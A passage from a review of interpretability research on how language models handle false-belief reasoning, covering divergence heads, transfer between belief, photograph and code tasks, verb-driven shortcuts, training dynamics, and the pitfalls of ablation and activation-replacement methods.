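Two tasks could use the same heads for different signals, so Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the signals are interchangeable. They chose 22 divergence heads by their effect on belief stories. For each head, they computed the difference between its average outputs on outdated and up-to-date prompts, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They added these differences to the heads' outputs to push outdated cases toward "up to date" and up-to-date cases toward "outdated". They scaled each push to the size of the natural difference in the task being tested, and subtracted the effect of a random push of the same size.

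On belief stories, the directions from photographs shifted the answer by 23.2 logits, those from beliefs by 20.9 and those from code by 15.6. The table shows each shift as a share of what the task's own directions achieved:

| Tested on | Directions from beliefs | Directions from photographs | Directions from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
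| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The first row is the best evidence in the paper. If these heads carried something about minds that belief answers depend on, photographs shouldn't be able to fully replace it. The belief directions had an advantage, because the researchers computed and tested them on the same prompts. When they assigned the directions to the wrong heads, the effect fell to within 1 logit of zero, so each head needs its own direction.

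Transfer is weaker in the other rows. Directions from code have less than a quarter of the full effect on photographs, and directions from either kind of story have less than half the full effect on code. The three tasks therefore share part of a signal, and each probably adds something of its own. Sahin and colleagues describe a shared direction that transfers between tasks, which is fair for beliefs but too simple for the other two tasks.

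Shifts in logits also don't show how many answers changed. In a separate experiment, the researchers subtracted four times the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories from the residual stream after layer 41. The answer heads then attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, and the gap between the two answers shrank by 13.5 logits on average. But the model still got 94% of the false-belief stories right, compared with 97% before. Some answer heads are in earlier layers, so they had probably already contributed to the answer before the subtraction.

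The reverse push had more effect. Adding the same difference to true-belief stories cut accuracy from 93% to 64%, while a random push of the same size cut it to 86%. Adding the difference also lowered the probability of the right answer to plain questions about where something is, from 0.90 to 0.63. We would expect this from a general signal for "use the old version", although damage from such a large push could have contributed.

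### Out of date, or just separate?

It is still unclear what the divergence heads register. In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location always comes first in the text, so a signal for "use the location mentioned first" would look the same as a signal for "this is out of date".

The programs only partly help with this. When the researchers used filler text to put the answer at the same position in both programs of a pair, the swaps had 89% to 99% of their usual effect, so the heads don't depend on the answer's exact position. But the filler doesn't change the order of the lines. The copy's answer still comes from the line that creates the list, and the alias's answer from the later line that changes it.

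Another test included questions about items that never change, for which both answers come from the first line. The researchers compared the heads' outputs across programs and measured which properties of a program correlated with similar outputs. After controlling for whether the item had changed, the outputs still correlated with whether the list was a copy (0.28). After controlling for whether the list was a copy, they no longer detectably correlated with whether the item had changed (0.02). The item's position in the text had a stronger correlation with the outputs (0.41). These correlations do not measure effects on the answer.

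If this result holds up, "divergence" is a slightly misleading name, because the heads would detect that b has its own version of the list, not that the value in question is out of date. For Alice, the equivalent would be "use her version of events", which should also apply when she is right. A story in which Alice drives away and nobody moves the truck would distinguish between the two interpretations. The existing stories and programs can't, because something always changes in them.

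A more serious limit is that all the swaps were made at the last token, by which point the model has already determined whether to use the old version. It has to infer this from what Alice saw in a belief story, from when the photographer took the picture in a photograph story, and from the command that made b in a program. A component specialized for minds could compute what Alice missed and pass the result to the shared heads, and these experiments wouldn't detect it.

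Sahin and colleagues say that finding no belief-specific mechanism doesn't show that none exists, and that their results don't establish whether the models also reason about minds as such. Sahin (2026) went further in an earlier version of the work, a June undergraduate thesis titled *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, concluding from the belief and photograph stories that the findings "argue against both mentalizing-specific and memorization accounts". The programs strengthened the case for general machinery, but the November paper's more cautious conclusion is still the right one.

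The case against memorized stories is also good but incomplete. Even if a model had memorized both the Sally-Ann plot and the textbook difference between a copy and an alias, separate memories wouldn't explain why the same heads handle both. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that a very abstract template might explain it, since their prompts are so regular. Single words can also push a model toward the outdated answer. Rivière and colleagues found that verbs such as "thinks" make models more likely to attribute a false belief, even when the character knows the truth.

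### One router for belief, fiction and the past

Steele and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way in July 2026. Linguists who study meaning formally tend to treat beliefs, fiction, tense and hypothetical situations as different phenomena because they follow different logical rules. For example, Anna can believe that Mark Twain wrote a book without believing that Samuel Clemens wrote it, although Twain and Clemens are the same man. Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces treats all four phenomena as one operation, in which a phrase such as "in the painting" or "Alice believes" opens a context where things can have different properties than they have outside it.

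To find out which view fits language models better, the researchers gave three small models texts in which a cup is blue in reality and green in some other context. They used distributed alignment search to learn an eight-dimensional subspace that controls which color the model gives for one context, such as a hypothetical one. They then applied it unchanged to beliefs, paintings and the past. Their transfer index is

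$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{success in other contexts} - \text{success of a random subspace}}{\text{success in its own context} - \text{success of a random subspace}}$$

If the subspace works every time in its own context and 83% of the time in others, and a random subspace works 37% of the time, the index is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or 0.73. The threshold for counting the mechanism as shared was set at 0.7 before the test.

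| Model | Success in other contexts | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% to 85% | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79% to 84% | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

Two of the three models only just passed, and both their ranges extended below 0.7. Paintings were a partial exception, since subspaces learned on them transferred less well, but transfer between beliefs and hypothetical situations was slightly better than the average transfer between different kinds of context.

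The color itself would also transfer to every context, so the researchers checked whether the subspace carries it. For paintings, as for belief, they copied from a text with a different color. The copied color appeared in at most 13% of cases, which rules out this explanation fairly well for paintings.

The phrase "one router" also needs qualification. In their study of belief, Steele and colleagues found separate routers for belief and reality. They reconcile the two results by saying that contexts other than reality share a router, but they haven't tested whether two such contexts, such as belief and fiction, have separate routers. In larger models, the router for "Alice used to believe" had no effect on "Alice believes", and vice versa. That is hard to explain if belief and the past share a single router, though the models and methods differ.

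The larger limit is that these texts state the belief outright. Pythia-2.8b has the highest transfer index, but Pythia models performed at chance when Rivière and colleagues tested whether they could infer a belief from what a character had seen. A model can therefore have the shared router without being able to infer what people believe.

Models may also use separate mechanisms to report a value and to reason from it. In one test, the model had to follow a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace that fully controlled which color the model reported never changed who got the object. In Falcon3-3B, the corresponding subspace changed the recipient about half the time. Theory of mind includes reasoning from beliefs, so a shared mechanism for reporting beliefs covers only part of theory of mind.

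### The same dispute about people

Psychologists debated this question about people long before anyone raised it about language models. Stone and Gerrans (2006), in *What's domain-specific about theory of mind?*, argue that a separate theory-of-mind mechanism may be unnecessary. They propose that simple specialized processes, such as following someone's gaze, feed general abilities that include self-control, embedding one thought in another, and metarepresentation (representing something as a representation). An impairment in either kind of process could make someone fail a false-belief task. They point out that patients with damage to the TPJ, the brain area that belief stories activate, do equally badly on belief tasks and on similar tasks that don't involve reasoning about minds.

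Saxe and Baron-Cohen (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, defend a specialized mechanism. They note that everyone agrees general abilities are necessary, since a child has to follow the story and hold back the tempting answer. The dispute is over whether a specialized mechanism is needed too. They consider autism the clearest evidence for one, because autistic children often fail false-belief tasks but pass false-photograph tasks. Stone and Gerrans attribute the same pattern to impaired social input, since photograph tasks don't require social input.

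Saxe and Baron-Cohen also give three criteria, accepted by both sides, for a mechanism that is specific to beliefs. They argue that the right TPJ meets all of them. Qwen's divergence heads meet only one:

| Criterion | Right TPJ | Divergence heads |
|---|---|---|
| Responds reliably to stories about beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Responds much less to matched stories about other representations | Yes | No |
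| Treats tasks without minds alike, whether or not they involve a representation | Yes | No, since they separate copies from aliases |

The comparison is rough, because the criteria concern how active a region is, while the mediation score measures effects on answers. But the brain studies show why shared mechanisms don't rule out specialized ones. Saxe and Baron-Cohen describe an experiment in which general control regions responded equally to beliefs and photographs, while other regions responded only to beliefs. A researcher who looked only at the control regions would have concluded that belief reasoning is entirely general.

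Stone and Gerrans rely partly on parsimony, which says that scientists shouldn't propose an extra mechanism if the known ones are enough. Parsimony is a weaker guide for a trained network, which has more than a thousand heads and where nothing obvious prevents redundant ones. But their positive proposal fits the results for language models quite well. The counterpart of following someone's gaze would be whatever mechanism infers from the text that Alice didn't see the truck move, and its output would go to general machinery that includes the divergence heads.

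### No separate faculty, or one made of shared parts

These results could mean that models have no separate faculty for theory of mind, only a general ability to keep different versions of the facts apart. They could also mean that theory of mind is real but made up of general parts. Stone and Gerrans, after all, don't conclude that people lack theory of mind.

The disagreement between the two readings is partly about what "having" theory of mind means. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) points out that it can mean attributing mental states to people at all, or doing so by a particular kind of computation. General machinery that produces the right attributions meets the first definition, but under the second it also matters whether the model reasons from something like a theory of how mental states cause actions.

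We think the second reading explains the ability better, and the first is more useful as a warning about where to look for it. If the divergence heads are general, disabling them to remove theory of mind should also impair answers about photographs and copied lists. This fits the finding that disabling units chosen with belief stories also harms entity tracking.

But general parts amount to theory of mind only if the model can combine them in the ways that understanding people requires. A signal that a belief is out of date isn't enough when two people are wrong in different ways. Suppose the truck goes from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and then to Maple Street. Alice saw neither move and Bob saw only the first, so both beliefs are out of date, but Alice would go to Elm Avenue and Bob to Juniper Lane. The model has to link each location to the person who believes the truck is there, perhaps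 with labels like those in the lookback mechanism. Sahin and colleagues used stories with only two possible answers, and they list this kind of test as an important next step.

Theory of mind also includes attributing mental states to oneself, which may be largely separate from the rest of theory of mind in language models. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, found that three small models' tendency to attribute minds to themselves and to technology could change substantially without a significant change in their scores on three theory-of-mind tests. One score fell by about 4 points (p = 0.06), so a modest effect remains possible. The result counts against a single faculty for everything to do with minds. But what a model says about its own consciousness may reflect how developers trained it to answer rather than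 how it represents minds.

Desires are another gap. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) define theory of mind as a coherent, abstract and consistent model of how mental states cause behavior. They tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on two sets of problems with the same logical structure. In one set, a character chooses between fruit in a nearby box and fruit in a basket 50 steps away; in the other, between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. If the model applied the same theory to both sets, its answers to one should predict its answers to the other.

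| What the model had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 |
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 |

The settings aren't quite equivalent, since a long wait for a film may deter people more than a short walk across a room. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the study didn't look inside it. But the difference in how it handles beliefs and desires is what we would expect from a model with a good general way of tracking versions of the facts and no unified theory of what people want and do.

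## Whether results carry over to other tests, models and training runs

Researchers who find a component using one set of belief stories usually want to generalize beyond those stories and that model. Whether the result carries over depends first on the test. If a model can pass the test by a shortcut, the component may serve that shortcut, and the finding may not hold even for a slightly different story about the same characters.

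### Small changes to familiar stories

Michal Kosinski tested 11 language models on 40 false-belief tasks he had written for them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in his 2024 results, about as many as six-year-old children. The same year, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests and did better than them on irony. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they used older tests, which GPT-4 had probably seen in training.

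An earlier model, GPT-3.5, had also done well on some of Kosinski's stories. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to those stories that should have changed the correct answer. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In another, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is at school.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer |
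|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The containers for the cat are transparent | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

These figures are for questions about what a character believes or thinks. When the bag was transparent and the model had to complete "She loves eating", it correctly favored "popcorn". Ullman initially reported a failure there too, apparently because of an extra space in the prompt, which was enough to reverse the answer.

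Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score, just as a machine that knows 5 × 5 but can't do 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply. That seems right for claims about a general ability, but a failure may not show which part of the ability is missing. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step. They found that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. A model could make this mistake even if its mechanism for tracking beliefs worked correctly.

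### Harder stories and newer models

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for stories that models get wrong. Its program, ExploreToM, builds stories from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private, and tracks who knows what. It tests the model on unfinished stories and prioritizes extending the ones that cause the most errors. On the hardest sets, Llama-3.1-70B got 0% of the questions right and GPT-4o got 9%.

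Because the program searches for failures, these scores show how badly a model can do, not how often it fails. GPT-4o got 61% right on a broader sample of the stories built to make it fail, and 68% right on stories built to make Llama fail.

About half of ExploreToM's questions have the same answer whichever character they ask about, so a model can answer them by tracking the facts alone. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions whose answer depends on the character. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models are poor at tracking the state of the world. This fits the finding that ablating units chosen with belief stories also harms entity tracking. But a model that too readily assumes characters are mistaken would also do badly on questions where everyone knows the truth.

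Training Llama-3.1-8B on ExploreToM stories raised its score on ToMi from 68% to 95%, but its score on FanToM, which uses long conversations, stayed below 1%. So even a large improvement on one belief test may not carry over to another.

Newer models have nearly solved the classic stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1, which are reasoning models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. All three got every Sally-Anne question right. On new stories that the researchers wrote based on Ullman's changes, Claude scored 71% with its reasoning turned on and 50% with it off.

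Every model failed one kind of altered story, where the object is in plain view. Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the right answer requires picturing the scene. The question may also be slightly ambiguous, since Adu could head for the chest before noticing the flower.

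Other tests rank recent models quite differently:

- In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where a character would wrongly expect to find an object. GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.
- On the false-belief part of *OmniToM* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama-3.1-8B, a model that several localization studies use, scored 55.
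- *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting. The differences it reports for false-belief tasks imply scores of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

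Two other studies from 2026 used the same 192 short stories as Rivière and colleagues, including the one in which Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge. The stories vary whether David sees the move and which place the text mentions first and last, so a model that always chose the first or the last place mentioned would score 50%. The final sentence is either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".

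Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models. Whether David saw the move reliably affected the answers of only 14. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models and found that the verb has opposite effects on the two kinds of story. These are the accuracies for three sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main phase of training:

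| Model | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The 13-billion-parameter model's 94% score on false-belief stories is less impressive given its 19% score on true-belief stories. When the sentence says "thinks", the model chooses the old place in 94% of the false-belief stories and 81% of the true-belief stories, a difference of only 13 points. With "goes to get", it chooses the old place in 54% and 10%, a difference of 44 points. So what David saw influences its answers much more when the question doesn't mention his thoughts.

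Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also makes people more likely to attribute a false belief, by about as much as it does in the typical model. This bias probably arises because speakers tend to say "knows" when they are sure that someone is right, so "thinks" suggests that the person may be mistaken. A model can learn this association from text without working out what David saw.

Training models to reason seems to make the bias stronger. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that it increased the effect of the verb, whereas ordinary instruction training reduced that effect somewhat. Benchmark results collected by de Haan and colleagues show a similar trade-off in OpenAI's o3-mini on a reworded version of ToMi. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so the average stayed at 64%. The larger o1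 didn't get worse on true beliefs with more reasoning, but at its highest setting it still scored 97% on false beliefs and only 49% on true ones.

### How a shortcut can look like a belief component

Ullman's question about Mark shows how this could mislead a localization study. Suppose a model follows two rules, neither of which involves what anyone believes. An attention head responds to phrases such as "while John is away" and promotes the first container in the story. If the head is inactive, the model names the last container.

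| Story and question | Right answer | With the head | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark moves the cat from the basket to the box while John is away. Where will John look? | Basket | Basket | Box |
| John watches Mark move the cat. Where will John look? | Box | Box | Box |
| Mark moves the cat while John is away. Where will Mark look? | Box | Basket | Box |

A researcher who used only the first two kinds of story would find strong but misleading evidence that this is a belief head. The head is more active when John's belief is false. Disabling it cuts the false-belief score from 100% to zero and leaves the true-belief score at 100%. Copying its activation from the first story into the second changes the answer from "box" to "basket", as it would for a belief head. The question about Mark reveals the shortcut, because disabling the head corrects the wrong answer. A story that mentioned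 the box before the basket would also reveal it.

Something similar happens in a real model. Rivière and colleagues asked OLMo 2 13B about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so always knows where it is. The model still tended to choose the old place when David had missed the move or when the question said that Marta "thinks", and the verb had the larger effect.

Changing the order of the containers can't expose a shortcut that depends on the verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a direction for such a shortcut in OLMo 2 7B Instruct by computing the difference between the model's activations on the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of the same stories. Each time, they used 11 of the 12 basic scenarios to compute the direction and tested it on the remaining one. Adding this "think vector" in layers 10 to 12 made the model more accurate on false-belief questions with "goes to get" and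 less accurate on the matching true-belief questions. Subtracting it had the opposite effects.

Researchers who tested only false-belief questions, as Chulo and Joshi did when they steered Gemma, could easily have mistaken this vector for one that improves theory of mind. Researchers could check any proposed belief component with fairly little work by testing it on these 192 stories with both verbs and asking about Marta as well as David.

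### What makes two components the same

Even with a good test, it is hard to say what it would mean to find the same component in a second model, where the numbering of layers and heads doesn't correspond to the first. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components could correspond. The examples here apply them to heads that register whether a belief is out of date:

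| Kind of match | What it would mean for these heads |
|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that do this job |
| Position | The heads lie at a similar depth, such as two thirds of the way through the layers |
| Development | They form after a similar amount of training |
| Relations | They feed into the same kinds of heads, such as ones that retrieve the answer |
| Configuration | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry |

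Trott considers a match in function the minimum requirement, and probably the only strictly necessary one. The other matches make it more plausible that two models work the same way and don't just give the same answers.

Swaps are the strictest test of function described so far, because the same swap should produce the same predicted wrong answer in both models being compared. The best swap evidence is for the lookback mechanism, for which Prakash and colleagues got similar results in three models. The ablation evidence is weaker, since AlKhamissi and colleagues found an effect in only four of their ten models.

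Position seems to vary more. Llama-3-70B retrieves the answer word at the last token about 65% to 70% of the way through its layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, the answer heads that Sahin and colleagues found lie between 75% and 96% of the way through. The stories and methods differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it gives little reason to expect a fixed depth.

Trott examined the position and development of a much simpler component, a head that attends to the previous token. He used four small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers had trained each model nine times with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights, among other things. For each head, Trott measured the share of a token's attention that goes to the previous token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first.

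In models of every size, a strong previous-token head appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the output.

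If the location of such a simple head depends on the seed, retraining the same model could easily put a belief component in a different layer. None of the localization studies described so far tested this. Researchers can't use the Pythia seeds to test it for inferred beliefs, because even the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model performs at chance on the stories about David and Marta. They would need several training runs of a model that can pass, which would be expensive.

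Testing many finished models helps, but models from the same family aren't independent samples. Trott and colleagues found that they tend to give similar answers to the 192 stories. The probing results of Bortoletto and colleagues, which come from six Llama and six Pythia models, are therefore closer to evidence from two sources than from twelve.

### Facts first, beliefs later

Rivière and colleagues studied how belief reasoning develops by testing copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia saved during training. Only large models trained on a lot of text did better than chance. OLMo 2 7B and 13B reached that point late in the first stage of training, which covers about 4 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 5 trillion for the 13B. OLMo 2 1B didn't reach it, despite training on about as much text as the 7B model, and neither did Pythia 12B, which was trained on only 299 billion tokens.

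They also tested situation modeling, the ability to report basic facts about a story, such as where the wine was at the start or who moved it. OLMo 2 13B generally learned this before it learned to answer belief questions, and did better at it. We would expect this order if belief reasoning builds on tracking the facts.

One result doesn't fit, though. David first put the wine in the garage, but throughout training the model tended to name Marta when asked who did. Yet it did better on David's beliefs than on Marta's. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about minds.

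Some of the late improvement may also come from an increased general bias toward choosing the old place. Near the end of the first stage, accuracy suddenly rose on false-belief questions with "goes to get" and fell on true-belief questions with "thinks". An increase in this bias would produce both changes.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP, a grammar test, after 0.05% of its training text, but did better than chance on false-belief questions only after 12.5%. For a model trained on 5 trillion tokens, 12.5% is 625 billion, hundreds of times more than Pythia needed to form previous-token heads. Models may therefore form many general components early and only later combine them to answer belief questions.

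These two studies measured how models' answers changed during training, not how their components changed, so they can't confirm this. Wang and colleagues did follow a "belief head" through Pythia-1B's training, but that head may only copy an answer from the prompt. A better test would be to look for the lookback steps or the divergence heads in copies of OLMo 2 13B saved before and after it starts to pass.

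### Models that reason before they answer

The evidence on localizing beliefs comes mostly from open models with about 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these studies is Llama-3.1-405B. Some results rest mainly on one model. For example, Sahin and colleagues ran only selected analyses on a second. The texts are nearly all short English stories, and the model has to answer immediately, usually with a word or a letter.

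None of the localization studies described here examines a model's internals while it reasons at length. De Haan and colleagues tested only the behavior of reasoning models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues included models trained to reason, but scored their most probable words immediately after the story, before the models could do any reasoning.

This gap matters because a model can also store information in its written reasoning. Claude's reasoning about the flower includes the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. After writing such a sentence, a model can retrieve the conclusion from the text without inferring it again from the story. A localizer that records activations just before the final answer might then find components that retrieve the conclusion and miss the ones that inferred it.

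De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. If so, the same components might produce the inference at an earlier token. Researchers could begin to test this by editing the written reasoning so that Adu does know about the move. If the answer changes to the suitcase, the model is relying on what it wrote, and researchers could look for the inference at the token where it first wrote that Adu didn't know.

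## What disabling or swapping a component can prove

Better stories can expose a shortcut, but even with perfect stories, the result of an intervention can be ambiguous. A score can fall or stay the same for several reasons after researchers disable a component, and swapping a component can produce the predicted answer for a reason other than the one they proposed.

### A network with a spare part

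Suppose three components help a model answer questions about stories. A and B each work out where Alice thinks the truck is, and either is enough on its own. C copies the chosen street name from the story to the answer. Other parts of the model work out what a photograph shows, but they also rely on C. Grammar questions, such as whether "the keys are" is better than "the keys is", need none of the three. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

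| Disabled | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Grammar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A and B | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A researcher who disabled one component at a time would conclude that C matters and that A and B don't, even though only A and B have anything to do with beliefs.

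C would also look like a theory-of-mind component if beliefs were compared only with grammar. Including the photograph questions corrects this mistake. For the same reason, the harm to entity tracking in the ablations by Tsvilodub and colleagues is better evidence about specificity than the smaller effect on general language.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the same method to a computer chip whose workings engineers already understand. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of several video games would still start. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped every game. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, but Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that these are "Donkey Kong transistors", because they carry out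 simple functions, such as adding, that one game happens to depend on. A trained network could still have specialized parts, but finding a component that matters for only one of the tested tasks isn't enough to show that it does.

### Opposite deficits

Disabling A and B together lowers only the belief score. This could happen even in a model with no belief component, if belief questions were harder and any damage affected them first. That explanation would be much less plausible if disabling some other component lowered only the photograph score. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite deficits a double dissociation, and many have taken it as evidence of separate mental modules.

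Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation in a network that had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words. Plaut trained the network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning through feed-forward connections and recurrent ones, which feed activity back into the network. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words benefited more from the recurrent connections because they had more features of meaning than abstract words. Damage to the recurrent connections therefore mostly impaired concrete words, and damage to the feed-forward connections mostly impaired abstract words, although the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word.

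A double dissociation can arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, by Juola and Plunkett, describes a network with a single mechanism whose performance varies along a bell curve, so the two ends of the curve look like opposite deficits. Researchers run the same risk when they search 1,920 attention heads for the one that most harms performance on belief tasks when disabled and the one that most harms performance on photograph tasks.

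Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) defend the method, arguing from models of spelling that damage can still reveal a lot about networks whose modules have blurred boundaries. Chater takes the middle position that no general rule leads from a double dissociation to cognitive structure, and that each case needs judging on its merits, alongside other evidence. That seems right. The damage to Plaut's network showed that the two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word, but it would be a mistake to infer that each kind has its own module.

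Researchers studying language models often don't have even a single dissociation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the components behind six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. At the level of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, disabling a task's own components usually did more damage than disabling a random set. But with one of their two search methods, disabling them lowered the task's score by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's components. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

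Individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks were much more specific to a task, but the neurons selected varied from example to example. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. The selection also depended more on the search method than on the task. The overlap was 0.23 when two methods were applied to the same task, and 0.56 when one of those methods was applied to two different tasks.

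### What replaces a disabled component

A transformer component has no neutral "off" value, so disabling it means replacing its value with another. Most of the theory-of-mind ablations used zero, a value the component may never normally have.

Suppose a unit's activation is 6 when Alice's belief is out of date and 2 when it is up to date. Zero is even further from 6 than 2 is, so setting the unit to zero exaggerates the signal that Alice is right rather than removing the information. The model might then fail false-belief questions and do better on true-belief ones.

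Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. If a unit's activation is $a$ on one story and $a'$ on its partner, a replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. For the unit above, zeroing the activation is a dose of −2 in the false-belief story and +2 in the true-belief story, so the same ablation doubles the signal in both stories but also reverses it in the false-belief one. Replacing the activation with 4 gives a dose of 0 in both.

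Two common alternatives to setting a component's output to zero are mean replacement, which uses its average over many texts, and resampling, which uses its value from another text. Zeroing also affects normalization, the step in which a model rescales its final vector before scoring the possible next words. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head mattered most. The amplification occurred on 100% of those tokens with zeros, 98.75% with means and 91% with resampling. Zeroing another head could raise the right word's score even when that head had been supporting the word.

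The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests whether a circuit is enough on its own by keeping it and replacing the values of everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it was a resampled value. Zeros make the circuit look more sufficient because they also remove components that had made the answer less likely.

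Neither the mean nor resampling is always the right replacement. The mean of 6 and 2 is 4, which may be as unnatural a value for the unit as zero. Resampling brings in information from another text, which can also create effects. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits tested with resampling seemed slightly specialized for the kind of input they came from, but this advantage vanished with zeros and wasn't significant with means.

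Weights tend to average out near zero, so replacing them with their average is similar to zeroing them. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights with the average of their whole matrix had nearly the same effect as setting them to zero. So when Wu and colleagues replaced theory-of-mind weights with averages, the effect was probably not much milder than zeroing them. The best remedy is to try more than one replacement and trust a result more if it holds for each. Li and Subramani did this, and their main conclusions held with both means and zeros.

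### When other parts compensate

The spare component in the toy network has counterparts in real models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. They compared how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's chosen word with how much the score fell when they disabled that layer. The fall was often much smaller than the direct contribution, though one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers might also depend on the missing output.

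McGrath and colleagues found two reasons why disabling a component can have little effect. A later attention layer often contributed more to the chosen word's score than it had before, and late feed-forward blocks that normally lower that score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in score. They warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because disabling it has little effect.

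Rushing and Nanda found that models in several families also compensate when a single attention head is disabled. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score and disabling it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount made up varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head, so no fixed correction would work. Possibly 30% of the compensation came from normalization alone.

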